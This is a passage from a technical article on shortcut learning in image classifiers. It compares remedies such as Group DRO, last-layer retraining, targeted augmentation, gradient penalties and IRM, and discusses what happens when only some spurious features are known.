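Balancing by camera leaves the background rule's weighted accuracy unchanged at 95.0% (about 4,555 of the total weight of 4,795). The rule is also right on about 95% of each camera group, so checking accuracy by group would not reveal a problem.

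### Group DRO

The worst-group method of Sagawa and colleagues, whose full name is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), doesn't fix the weights in advance. It minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g(i)=g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

The sum runs over the examples in group g, so the formula again requires the group of every training example, though the trained classifier doesn't need the group of a new image. A mixture of groups can't have a higher average loss than its worst group, so Group DRO in effect minimises the worst loss over all possible mixtures. It therefore protects against changes in the proportions of the chosen groups. If the groups are defined by camera, it protects against a change of cameras but not of backgrounds.

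The work needed to label groups depends on the feature. Sagawa and colleagues also used a task on pairs of sentences, in which a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions in the training data often contain the words "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so a model can use these words as a shortcut. A program can quickly search the 206,175 training examples for the four words, but somebody first has to think of them. With training stopped early, worst-group accuracy on this task was 66.0% for ordinary training and 77.7% for Group DRO.

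Group DRO can fail even with correct group labels. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, which leaves little for Group DRO to correct. On CelebA, ordinary training and Group DRO both fitted the training set almost perfectly and had the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%. Making weight decay, a penalty on large weights, a thousand times stronger raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, while that of ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

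Developers usually choose such settings by comparing versions of a model on held-out data, called a validation set. Measuring worst-group accuracy on this set requires group labels too. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several remedies on small datasets with strong shortcuts and found that the validation sets contained too few minority examples for reliable tuning.

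### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, needs group labels for fewer examples. A developer trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer alone:

$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\ell\big(w^{\top}\phi(x),\,y\big)$$

Here φ(x) is the list of numbers the frozen layers compute from the image, w is the weights of the last layer, and B is a set with equally many examples from every group. Assembling B requires knowing the groups. According to Delzer and Bender, B was a quarter the size of the training set in the original experiments. The smallest group limits the size of B, so the Waterbirds training images could supply only 4 × 56 = 224 examples. DFR also works better if B consists of images the network hasn't trained on, probably because a network can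 classify minority examples it has memorised without using the bird.

Retraining the last layer changes only how the network combines the features in φ(x), so DFR suffices only if those features already represent the core. Tsoy and Konstantinov's pretrained networks seem to have met this condition, because training the last layer on clean data removed most of their extra error.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports one case where the condition seems to hold and one where it doesn't. The first uses a network pretrained on ImageNet and a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. The second uses a network trained from random weights and small photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts (a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating). Alavi tested DFR and also retrained the last layer on edited images in which the shortcuts no longer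 predicted the label.

| Worst-group accuracy | Birds, pretrained network | Cats and dogs, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| DFR | 89.6% | 43.6% |
| Last layer retrained on edited images | 95.7% | 19.0% |
| All layers trained on edited images | 98.2% | 71.3% |

The pretrained network evidently had usable features for birds. Alavi concludes that the other network never represented the animals and used the shortcuts to reach 99.2% on ordinary test images. The bottom row supports this, because training all the layers on edited images brought worst-group accuracy close to the roughly 73% possible from the animals alone. DFR's 43.6% is no better than guessing. DFR also lacked data, since each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time, and the expected number of images in which all four disagreed with it was only 0.05 out of 8,000.

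The difference between 95.7% and 19.0% doesn't measure the effect of pretraining alone, because the two cases also differ in the images, the network and the number of shortcuts. A developer can't use ordinary test accuracy to find the shortcut or to check whether a network represents the core feature.

### Editing the spurious feature

Targeted augmentation trains the network on edited copies of the examples. Alavi's version minimises

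$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(\theta;(T(x_i),y_i))+\mu\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid T(x_i))\big)\Big]$$

T is the edit, and p is the network's probabilities for the labels. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much these probabilities differ between the original and the edited image, and μ sets the weight of that difference. Only T depends on the shortcut. It should replace the spurious feature's value with one chosen at random, regardless of the label, and leave everything else unchanged. On Waterbirds, a developer could cut out each bird and toss a coin to decide whether to paste it onto land or water. Like reweighting, this makes the background useless as a predictor, and it works even if the original data contain no waterbirds on land, because the edit creates them.

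T achieves nothing if it leaves the spurious feature in place, and it does harm if it alters the core feature. One candidate edit for Alavi's bird photographs pasted in a bird of the other kind but kept the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6% when the training data included this edit.

The log-odds calculation for imperfect cues shows why faulty edits do harm. If a core cue agrees with the label 99% of the time, its weight is 4.60. If a tenth of the edits mistakenly swap the bird, the agreement drops to 89.2% and the weight to 2.11, so any spurious cue that the edits don't randomise has more influence on the answer. Generative models can now produce edits automatically, but someone still has to check them for such mistakes.

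For the X-rays of Zech and colleagues, T would have to make an image from Mount Sinai look as if it came from NIH, without changing the lungs. Painting over the metal token probably wouldn't be enough, and nobody can write an edit to remove a trace of the hospital that they haven't noticed.

### Marking the irrelevant region

Right for the Right Reasons, a method that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, leaves the images as they are and penalises the network's use of certain parts of them. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, give its loss for one example as

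$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\,\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f_\theta(x)\big\|_2^2+\beta\,\|\theta\|_2^2$$

f is the network's output, and the gradient ∇f measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. The mask m is 1 at irrelevant pixels and 0 at relevant ones, and it is the only term that requires outside knowledge. The symbol ⊙ multiplies m and ∇f pixel by pixel, so only the irrelevant region contributes to the penalty. The last term is weight decay, and λ and β set the strength of the two penalties.

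A developer can fill in m without naming the shortcut, by outlining the bird and marking everything else as irrelevant. This also covers unsuspected shortcuts outside the outline, such as a photographer's signature in the corner, but not a tint or camera trace that extends over the bird. Someone must also know where the core feature is, which is easy when the feature is a duck but may require a radiologist when it is pneumonia.

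Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, also start from knowledge of the core, assuming that experts can supply a set of known concepts free of shortcuts. Their first approach fits a model to those concepts, then lets it learn further, unknown concepts to account for what remains. They show that this fails if the shortcut correlates with the unknown concepts, and propose a second approach that adds a penalty to address this.

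Right for the Right Reasons penalises the gradient only at the training image, so the network's output may hardly respond to a tiny change in the background yet respond strongly to a larger one. Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient anywhere within a set distance of the image, allowing changes only inside the masked region. On a synthetic set of digits with a decoy cue, worst-group accuracy was 22.4% with ordinary training, 85.4% with the original penalty and 94.7% with the best of their versions. On photographs of skin lesions, the figures were 51.7%, 63.0% and 78.2%.

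Their method also needs fewer masks. They report that masks on 20% of the training examples can be enough. In their test on the digits, one version did equally well with any proportion of masks except 0%, which leaves the penalty no region to act on.

### Separating the feature inside the network

Independence penalties act on the network's internal representation of the image. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several that split this representation into two parts, z₁ and z₂, and minimise

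$$\tfrac12\big[\ell(C_1(z_1),y)+\ell(C_2(z_2),s)\big]+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2)$$

C₁ predicts the label from z₁, and C₂ predicts s, the value of the spurious feature, from z₂. D measures the statistical dependence between z₁ and z₂, and λ sets the weight of D. One choice for D is distance correlation, which is zero only if z₁ and z₂ are independent. D can be computed without any annotation, but the loss for C₂ requires s for each training example. Without that loss, z₁ could still contain the background even if z₁ and z₂ were independent.

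An adversarial version drops the split and uses a single representation z. It minimises

$$\ell(C_1(z),y)-\lambda\,\ell(C_2(z),s)$$

with respect to the representation and C₁, while C₂ keeps learning to predict s as well as it can. The minus sign rewards a representation from which even the best C₂ can't recover s. On one set of chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and s was the patient's sex, which hospitals often record. For an unsuspected feature, there is no column in the records to use as s.

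These penalties can conflict with the task. In the Waterbirds training data, even a representation that contained only the bird would depend statistically on the background, because 95% of the birds appear on a matching background. Reducing that dependence to zero would require discarding information about the bird. Balancing the groups first removes this conflict, which may be why Müller and Berens got their best results by combining balancing with a penalty, and did better than with balancing alone.

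### Projecting out a direction

Concept projection assumes that the spurious feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes. Delzer and Bender describe a version that inserts an extra step after that layer, replacing each list of activations h with

$$h' = h - v\,v^{\top}(h-\bar h)$$

Here v is the direction of the spurious feature, scaled to length 1, and h̄ is the average activation of images without the feature. The product vᵀ(h − h̄) is the distance from h̄ to h along v. Subtracting this distance along v gives all images the same value in that direction, so later layers can no longer use it.

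Finding v requires labelled examples. For a feature that is either present or absent, one standard estimate of v is the average activation of images with the feature minus the average of images without it. The images must all come from one class, for example landbirds on water and landbirds on land. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of images with a water background show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those with a land background, so comparing all water images with all land images would mostly find the direction for "waterbird". Because the comparison uses only one class, the method can also work when one group is empty, provided that some class includes both backgrounds.

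Even a correct v may cause damage, because the projection also removes any part of the core feature that lies along v. If the cosine of the angle between v and the core feature's direction is 0.6, 80% of the core signal remains, but if it is 0.95, less than a third does. A related method also needs v, but it leaves the activations alone and penalises the output's sensitivity along v, which allows a developer to apply the correction only to chosen classes.

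### Using environments instead of names

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut. Its input is training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, in which the spurious feature has different strengths of association with the label. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e}R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e$$

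Φ turns the input into features, w is the classifier that uses them, and w∘Φ is the whole model. R is the average loss in environment e. The constraint requires a single w to be the best possible classifier for those features in every environment. Someone has to supply e, a record of which environment each example came from.

The two parts of the Coloured MNIST training data can serve as environments. By the log-odds formula, the best weight for colour is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the first part and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the second. No single classifier that uses colour is best in both, so the constraint rules out features that include colour. The best weight for shape is 1.10 in both, so the constraint allows it.

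If someone pools the data and splits them at random, colour agrees with the label about 85% of the time in each half. The best weight for colour is then 1.73 in both halves, so IRM's constraint no longer excludes it. Splitting the data by an irrelevant attribute has the same effect, so IRM fails with badly chosen environments much as reweighting fails with badly chosen groups.

The constraint can also exclude the core feature if that feature's reliability differs between environments, which could happen if two hospitals label pneumonia by different standards. Müller and Berens note that when nobody has recorded the environments, some methods divide the data using prior knowledge of the spurious correlation. These methods again require the developer to know the shortcut.

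### Remedies that treat all features alike

Many routine techniques for improving generalisation can be used without knowing what the shortcut is, which raises the question of whether anyone needs to identify it. Weight decay, for example, penalises every weight in the same way, and a uniform sensitivity penalty limits how strongly the output depends on any feature.

The toy classifier from the discussion of margins, with a core feature of size 1 and a spurious feature of size 3, shows what such a penalty does. Its output is a weighted sum of the features, so its gradient is the pair of weights. With a mask that marks the second feature as irrelevant, the Right for the Right Reasons penalty is 0.09λ for the weights (0.1, 0.3), which rely mainly on the shortcut, and zero for (1, 0), which don't use it. Without a mask, both weights are penalized, and the penalties are 0.1λ and λ, so the penalty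 is ten times larger for the classifier that doesn't use the shortcut.

Weight decay has the same formula here and the same effect. Both penalties favour the larger feature, so they would favour the core feature if it had size 3 and the spurious feature had size 1.

On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues raised the weight decay coefficient from 0.0001 to 1. Worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with ordinary training but rose from 76.9% to 84.6% with Group DRO. Strong weight decay prevents a network from memorising every training image, so it misclassifies some of them. With ordinary training, the network misclassified most of the smallest group, and worst-group accuracy was only 35.7% even on the training set. Group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy at 97.5% because it had the group labels. Ghitu and colleagues argue that Right for the Right Reasons also needs strong weight decay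 to work well, but that weight decay hampers learning from the core features because it applies regardless of which features matter.

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, compared uniform and targeted penalties using images of coloured digits. They trained a network to describe each image with a short list of numbers, one of which turned out to represent colour, and then added random noise to these numbers while training a classifier on them. For small amounts of noise, this works roughly like a sensitivity penalty on each number. On test images with the colours reversed, equal noise on every number didn't improve accuracy, but noise proportional to each number's correlation with the label raised it from about 10% to between 65% and 70%.

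The method assumes that the shortcut correlates with the label more strongly than the core feature does, so no one had to specify that colour was the shortcut. The assumption was true of these digits, where colour matched the label 90% of the time and shape 75%. If the core feature had the stronger correlation, it would receive the most noise.

Standard augmentation has helped in some cases. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained networks to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays with artificial shortcuts added. Mixup blends two images and their labels, cutout blanks out a random patch, and CutMix fills the patch with a piece of another image. The table gives results for shortcuts with 95% prevalence in the training data. Each figure is the gap between the share of collapsed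 lungs detected when the shortcut pointed to the right answer and the share detected when it pointed to the wrong one. A gap of 0 means the shortcut made no difference, and 1 means it decided every case.

| | Noise over the whole image | Square in a fixed place | Square in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data without the shortcut | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Ordinary training | 0.939 | 0.912 | 0.791 |
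| Mixup | 0.927 | 0.987 | 0.693 |
| Cutout | 0.950 | 0.912 | 0.636 |
| CutMix | 0.975 | 0.325 | 0.142 |
| Small rotations and flips | 0.899 | 0.779 | 0.813 |
| Group DRO | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.702 |

CutMix greatly reduced reliance on the squares but did not reduce reliance on the noise. This is probably because a pasted patch can cover a square or carry it into an image with the other label, but can replace only part of the noise, which extends over the whole image. On photographs of skin lesions, small rotations and flips reduced the gap for the fixed square from 0.861 to 0.205, far more than on the X-rays. These techniques can work well, but which one works depends on the form of the shortcut, so a developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't use its form to choose between them.

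Group DRO did badly here even though it had group labels. This may be because Boland and colleagues used the recommended settings without tuning them; Group DRO's results on Waterbirds and CelebA depended heavily on weight decay. For every method in the table, the researchers decided when to stop training by the loss on a validation set in which they had made the shortcut equally common in both classes. A developer who didn't know the shortcut would lack this advantage.

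Boland and colleagues had also balanced the classes and applied weight decay throughout, yet ordinary training still relied on the shortcuts. Balancing the classes doesn't help much. In Waterbirds, it gives every waterbird a weight of 2.15 and every landbird 0.65, just as balancing by camera did, and the background rule is still right on 95% of the total weight.

Another way to avoid choosing is to apply many different edits. Alavi tried this with twelve kinds of rewriting on the task of judging pairs of sentences. On a test set designed to expose shortcuts, accuracy was 59.0% after ordinary training, 62.3% to 62.8% with methods that tried to select the relevant rewrites, and 64.7% after training on all twelve. On the bird photographs, however, edits drawn at random from a list gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.3%, compared with 98.2% for edits chosen to match the two shortcuts, the background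 and the watermark. Random edits did worse even though the list covered both shortcuts, and they can't remove a shortcut that no edit on the list changes.

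## What happens when only some of the shortcuts are known

Developers usually know some of the likely shortcuts, such as backgrounds, watermarks and hospital markings, because these have caused trouble before. It seems reasonable to treat those and accept an imperfect result. Treating each one tends to improve the classifier's worst case somewhat, but it can also introduce errors on some inputs. A classifier may get some images right only because one shortcut cancels out another, and treating just one of the two can make it get those images wrong.

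### Cars with two shortcuts

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) provided the first systematic evidence of this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They named it after the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Their dataset, UrbanCars, contains composite pictures, each with a car in the centre, a background, and a second object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fireplugs and stop signs. Country backgrounds include forest and field roads, and country objects include cows and horses.

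The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training pictures, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set contains every combination equally often.

Li and colleagues compared how methods performed with labels for both shortcuts and with labels for only one. Besides Group DRO and DFR, they tried subsampling, which discards training examples until all groups are the same size. In the table, average accuracy weights the groups by their share of the training data. The last three columns give the difference between this average and the accuracy on pictures with the wrong background, the wrong object, or both.

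| Method and labels used | Average accuracy | Only background wrong | Only object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO, background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling, both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Subsampling, background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
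| Subsampling, object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| DFR, both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| DFR, background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| DFR, object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

In all six rows with labels for one shortcut, the gap for the other shortcut is larger than with ordinary training. Subsampling by object increased the gap most. The resulting network correctly classified about 33% of pictures in which only the background was wrong (such as a sedan on a forest road next to a fireplug), compared with about 82% after ordinary training.

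Worst-group accuracy would have hidden most of this damage. When Group DRO had only background labels, accuracy on pictures with both features wrong rose from 29.3% to 39.5%, so by that measure the method had helped. But accuracy on pictures with only the object wrong fell from 86.5% to 69.1%, and those pictures are 19 times as common in the training data. Li and colleagues introduced the separate gaps for this reason.

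Labels for both shortcuts prevented the problem but lowered average accuracy. Alavi, who rebuilt UrbanCars with the original code, reports 4,000 training images per class. In about 10 images per class, neither shortcut feature matches the class, so subsampling into eight equal groups keeps about 80 of the 8,000 images. Training on so few images probably explains the average accuracy of 71.1%. A third shortcut of the same strength would reduce the expected size of the smallest group to half an image per class. Methods that depend on groups therefore become harder to use as more shortcuts are labeled, even if every shortcut is correctly identified.

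Remedies that don't use labels had similar problems. CutMix reduced the gap for the wrong object from 11.2 to 4.8 points but increased the gap for the wrong background from 15.3 to 45.0. Spectral decoupling reduced the object gap to 3.6 points but left the background gap almost unchanged at 15.0.

Some methods infer the groups from a partly trained network, and their results depended on when that training stopped. After one pass over the data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After a second pass, both figures were just over 71%. *Just Train Twice* reduced the background gap and increased the object gap when it used the network from the first pass, and did the reverse when it used the one from the second. When a network learns its shortcuts at different times, groups inferred from any single stopping point don't capture them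 all.

Li and colleagues also proposed a remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit and another classifier to predict which of these layers suits a given image. On UrbanCars it reached 96.7% average accuracy, with gaps of 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It doesn't need labels for individual images, but a developer must list every shortcut and supply an edit for each.

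### A shortcut that ImageNet's users had missed

A complete list of shortcuts is hard to write even for a dataset that thousands of researchers have used. Li and colleagues found that many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one. A standard network classified 48% of those validation photographs correctly, compared with 76% of images across all thousand classes.

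To test for this shortcut, Li and colleagues added a transparent watermark to every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. The standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it classified a watermarked pencil sharpener as a carton. The watermark raised its accuracy on actual cartons by 40 points. Across all the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, lost less than 5 points, but its accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points. They also found watermarked cartons in one of the web collections used to train such models, so training on a larger dataset can teach a model the same shortcut.

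They also tested whether treating one of ImageNet's shortcuts makes another worse. Training on images with altered textures reduced the network's dependence on texture, but the boost that the watermark gave to carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points. Training on altered backgrounds had the same effect. This evidence is much weaker than the UrbanCars results. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a change of 6 points is only three photographs of cartons. The other increases were also small. Altering textures, for example, raised the measure of reliance on backgrounds from 5.19 to 5.66 points.

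### An additive rule

Alavi offers a theory of when treating one shortcut does harm. In this theory, the core feature and each shortcut have a strength s. A shortcut is aligned on an image if it points to the right label and flipped if it points to the wrong one. The margin of a group is

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{untreated, aligned}} s_j - \sum_{\text{untreated, flipped}} s_j$$

The classifier gets the group right if M is greater than zero, that is, if the core and the aligned untreated shortcuts together outweigh the flipped untreated ones.

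The rule follows from the log-odds calculation for imperfect cues, where a cue that agrees with the label a fraction p of the time has strength ln(p/(1 − p)). Treating a shortcut means giving it a random value in every training image, so it agrees with the label half the time. Its strength is then ln 1 = 0, and it drops out of the sum. The same rule holds for the maximum-margin separator when the core and the untreated shortcuts predict the training labels perfectly, but there each feature's strength is the square of its size.

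Suppose the core has strength 1, the background 1.5 and the object 1. The table gives the margin of each group.

| | Nothing treated | Object treated | Background treated | Both treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flipped | +3.5 | +2.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Only background flipped | +0.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Only object flipped | +1.5 | +2.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Both flipped | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |

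With nothing treated, the classifier gets the second group right because the car and the object together outweigh the background (1 + 1 − 1.5 = +0.5). Treating the object removes its contribution, and the margin falls to −0.5. The worst group's margin rises from −1.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that, in general, treating another shortcut always raises the lowest margin, so worst-group accuracy can't fall, but it lowers the margin in every group where that shortcut was aligned.

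The improvement in the worst group may have no practical value. In this example, worst-group accuracy is zero in each of the first three columns because a margin of exactly 0 counts as an error. If the groups were as common as in the UrbanCars training set, the classifier would be wrong on 0.25% of pictures with neither shortcut treated, 5% with either one treated alone, and none with both treated.

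Treating only some of the shortcuts is enough when the core is stronger than all the untreated shortcuts combined. Suppose the core agrees with the label 99% of the time (strength 4.60) and each of two shortcuts agrees 95% of the time (2.94). The two shortcuts together can outweigh the core, but neither can alone, so treating either one is enough. If the shortcuts differ in strength, the fewest need treatment when they are treated from strongest to weakest until the core outweighs the rest combined.

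Checking this condition requires an upper limit on the combined strength of the unidentified shortcuts. Even if each one is weak, together they can be stronger than the core feature. For example, ten untreated cues that each agree with the label 60% of the time, and err independently, have a combined strength of about 4.05, while a core feature that agrees 98% of the time has a strength of 3.89.

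The rule comes from a new preprint, and its theory covers a simplified linear model in which the cues err independently for a given label and every training example is edited. When Alavi edited only half the examples in a simulation, 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Alavi also discloses using AI extensively to help develop the theory, draft the proofs, write the code and interpret the results, among other tasks.

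### Tests of the rule on image networks

Alavi tested the rule on a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts: the background, which matches the bird 95% of the time, and a watermark, which matches it 90% of the time. Because the pictures are composites, Alavi could edit each shortcut exactly, without relying on the paper's automatic search for shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with nothing treated, 85.8% with only the watermark treated, 93.4% with only the background treated, and 98.2% with both. The ordinary network had relied more on the background than on the watermark, so the larger gain from treating the background fits the advice to start with the strongest shortcut.

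Some groups lost accuracy, as the rule predicts. When Alavi treated only the background, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures with only the watermark flipped. When Alavi treated only the watermark, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures with only the background flipped. These losses are much smaller than those on UrbanCars. They are also partial, whereas the linear model gets a whole group either right or wrong. This is probably because some birds are easier to recognise than others, so losing a shortcut matters only for the hardest ones.

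The rule also implies that once the background is treated, flipping it should make no difference, so pictures with only the watermark flipped should be about as hard as pictures with both flipped. The results fit this prediction. Accuracy was 93.5% on pictures with only the watermark flipped, and no group was below 93.4%.

In a more demanding test, Alavi used the photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts and trained networks with every possible combination of treated shortcuts. Alavi then measured how treating one more shortcut changed group accuracy, for a total of 512 changes. About 72% of the changes were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those were in the predicted direction. When the newly treated shortcut had been aligned and another was still flipped, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

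One prediction failed. Treating another shortcut should not affect a group whose flipped shortcuts have all been treated, but such groups lost an average of 8.5 points. Alavi attributes this to photographs in which the network couldn't recognise the animal clearly enough and had relied on an aligned shortcut to get the right answer. These photographs violate the rule's assumption that the core feature indicates the right label in every test image.

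Alavi tested whether learning to ignore several shortcuts teaches a network to ignore others of the same general kind, and the results gave no sign that it does. Alavi added four more artificial shortcuts and treated only the original four. On groups where only untreated shortcuts were flipped, accuracy was 42.4 points lower than with ordinary training. Of these 15 groups, 11 lost a significant amount of accuracy and none gained. A network with better features for recognizing the animals would probably lose less, since this one had no pretraining and the animals were a weaker cue than any of the shortcuts.

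### Whether the network relies more on the other shortcut

Li and colleagues describe the remaining shortcut as amplified, but the additive rule can explain a wider gap without any increase in reliance on that shortcut. When the cues are imperfect, mitigating the object shortcut doesn't change the background's weight. The classifier makes more mistakes only because the object no longer counteracts the background.

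Alavi's rerun of UrbanCars suggests that this distinction matters in practice. Just Train Twice increased the object gap to 16.4 points, from 10.1 with ordinary training. But it also reduced the share of the network's answers that changed when the object in a test picture was replaced, from 18.0% to 13.7%. By the second measure, the network was less sensitive to the object, even though it did worse on pictures where only the object was wrong.

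Real amplification can also occur. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) had already shown this in linear regression with fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights then fit the data, and Khani and Liang assume that training picks the smallest. Suppose a core feature and two spurious features all equal 1 in the only training example, and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 on each feature. Removing one spurious feature raises the weights on the other two to 1, so the model relies more on the remaining spurious feature.

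They found a small effect of this kind in a network that predicted from CelebA photographs whether a person was wearing lipstick. The network also received an input stating whether the person was wearing earrings, the spurious feature. Setting that input to its least favourable value for each photograph lowered accuracy by 15.4 points when the network had hair colour as another input, and by 16.8 points when it didn't. For people with earrings but no lipstick, removing hair colour lowered ordinary accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3%.

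### What removing a spurious feature can cost

A remedy may also lower accuracy when no second shortcut is involved, as expected if the core feature predicts the label imperfectly. For example, treating all four shortcuts in Alavi's cats and dogs data lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 99.2% to about 73%.

Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the core features determine the answer. Suppose the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, so the model ignores z₂. With s, the smallest weights that fit are 1 on z₁, 0 on z₂ and 1 on s. The prediction is then z₁ + s = 2z₁ + 2z₂, which is correct for every input.

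In this example, s happens to help. If s were z₁ − 2z₂, the training example would look the same, but the model would predict 2z₁ − 2z₂, which is worse than ignoring z₂. Whether removing s helps therefore depends on how s and y relate to z₂, which the training example doesn't show. Khani and Liang prove that no measure based only on the observed values of s and y can determine in general whether removing s will help. In particular, balancing the data so that s and y are unrelated doesn't guarantee that it will.

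In the main CelebA experiment, the earrings input was removed from a network trained on 1,000 labelled photographs, and the results were averaged over 50 runs.

| | Share of people | With the earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
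| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the earrings input helped the two groups that contradicted the association between lipstick and earrings, and hurt the two that fitted it, which together made up 67.8% of people. The average fell by only one point. In a similar test with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the two networks shrank as the number of training examples grew, so the harm from removal is partly due to scarce data. The earrings experiment is also simpler than most real cases because earrings were a separate input that the researchers could delete, although any earrings visible in the photograph were still available to the second network.

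These results don't justify keeping a shortcut that may fail after deployment. Khani and Liang also prove that if s can take any value regardless of the core features, the linear model without s has the lower worst-case error. They recovered most of the lost average accuracy by training a network without the earrings input to copy the first network's answers on 50,000 unlabelled photographs. The new network reached 83.2% accuracy, but they again had to know which feature to remove.

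### Shortcuts that benchmark annotations leave out

A list of shortcuts taken from a benchmark's annotations may also be incomplete. Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) report in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* that the annotations in standard benchmarks don't fully capture the spurious correlations in the data. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023) makes a related criticism, that real data has multiple spurious correlations, some harder to learn than others, and the usual datasets lack this variety. Tests on these datasets therefore give a poor idea of how well a remedy would work on other data.

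Most studies that predict hair colour from CelebA's photographs, for example, treat gender as the only spurious feature. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) adds five more candidates from the dataset's annotations: having no beard, being young, wearing heavy makeup, wearing lipstick, and having pale skin. They were chosen because their distributions are heavily imbalanced, which makes them possible shortcuts but doesn't prove that networks use them. If all six features were shortcuts, dividing the photographs by hair colour and every feature would give 2⁷ = 128 groups instead of the usual four. A remedy could do well on the usual four and still fail badly on some of the 128.

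ImageNet has no shortcut labels, so researchers have to find its shortcuts one at a time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) describes a search for attributes whose presence made a large difference to CLIP's accuracy on a class. After inspecting the highest-ranked attributes, the researchers reported several previously unknown shortcuts, including babies' faces as a cue for pacifiers. They also considered using CelebA, but found that CLIP's accuracy didn't drop on the group where a drop would be expected from the standard annotations. An annotated list can therefore include a feature that doesn't reduce a particular model's accuracy, as well as omit features that do.

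## Whether training data alone can reveal the shortcut

Lists of known shortcuts are rarely complete, so an algorithm that could find the shortcut from the training data alone would be useful. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm can do this in general.

A learner may get inputs and labels pooled from several environments, with no record of which environment each example came from. Two different causal processes can produce the same joint distribution of inputs and labels. In one, a first feature keeps its association with the label when conditions change and a second feature doesn't, while in the other the reverse is true. A procedure that uses only the distribution has to return the same answer for both processes, so it is wrong about at least one. More examples from the same sources wouldn't help, because the problem remains even when the learner knows the distribution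 exactly.

Lin and colleagues treat the direct causes of the label as the stable features, because the label's dependence on them stays the same under any change that doesn't act on the label itself. Other features may lose their association with the label.

### One distribution, two explanations

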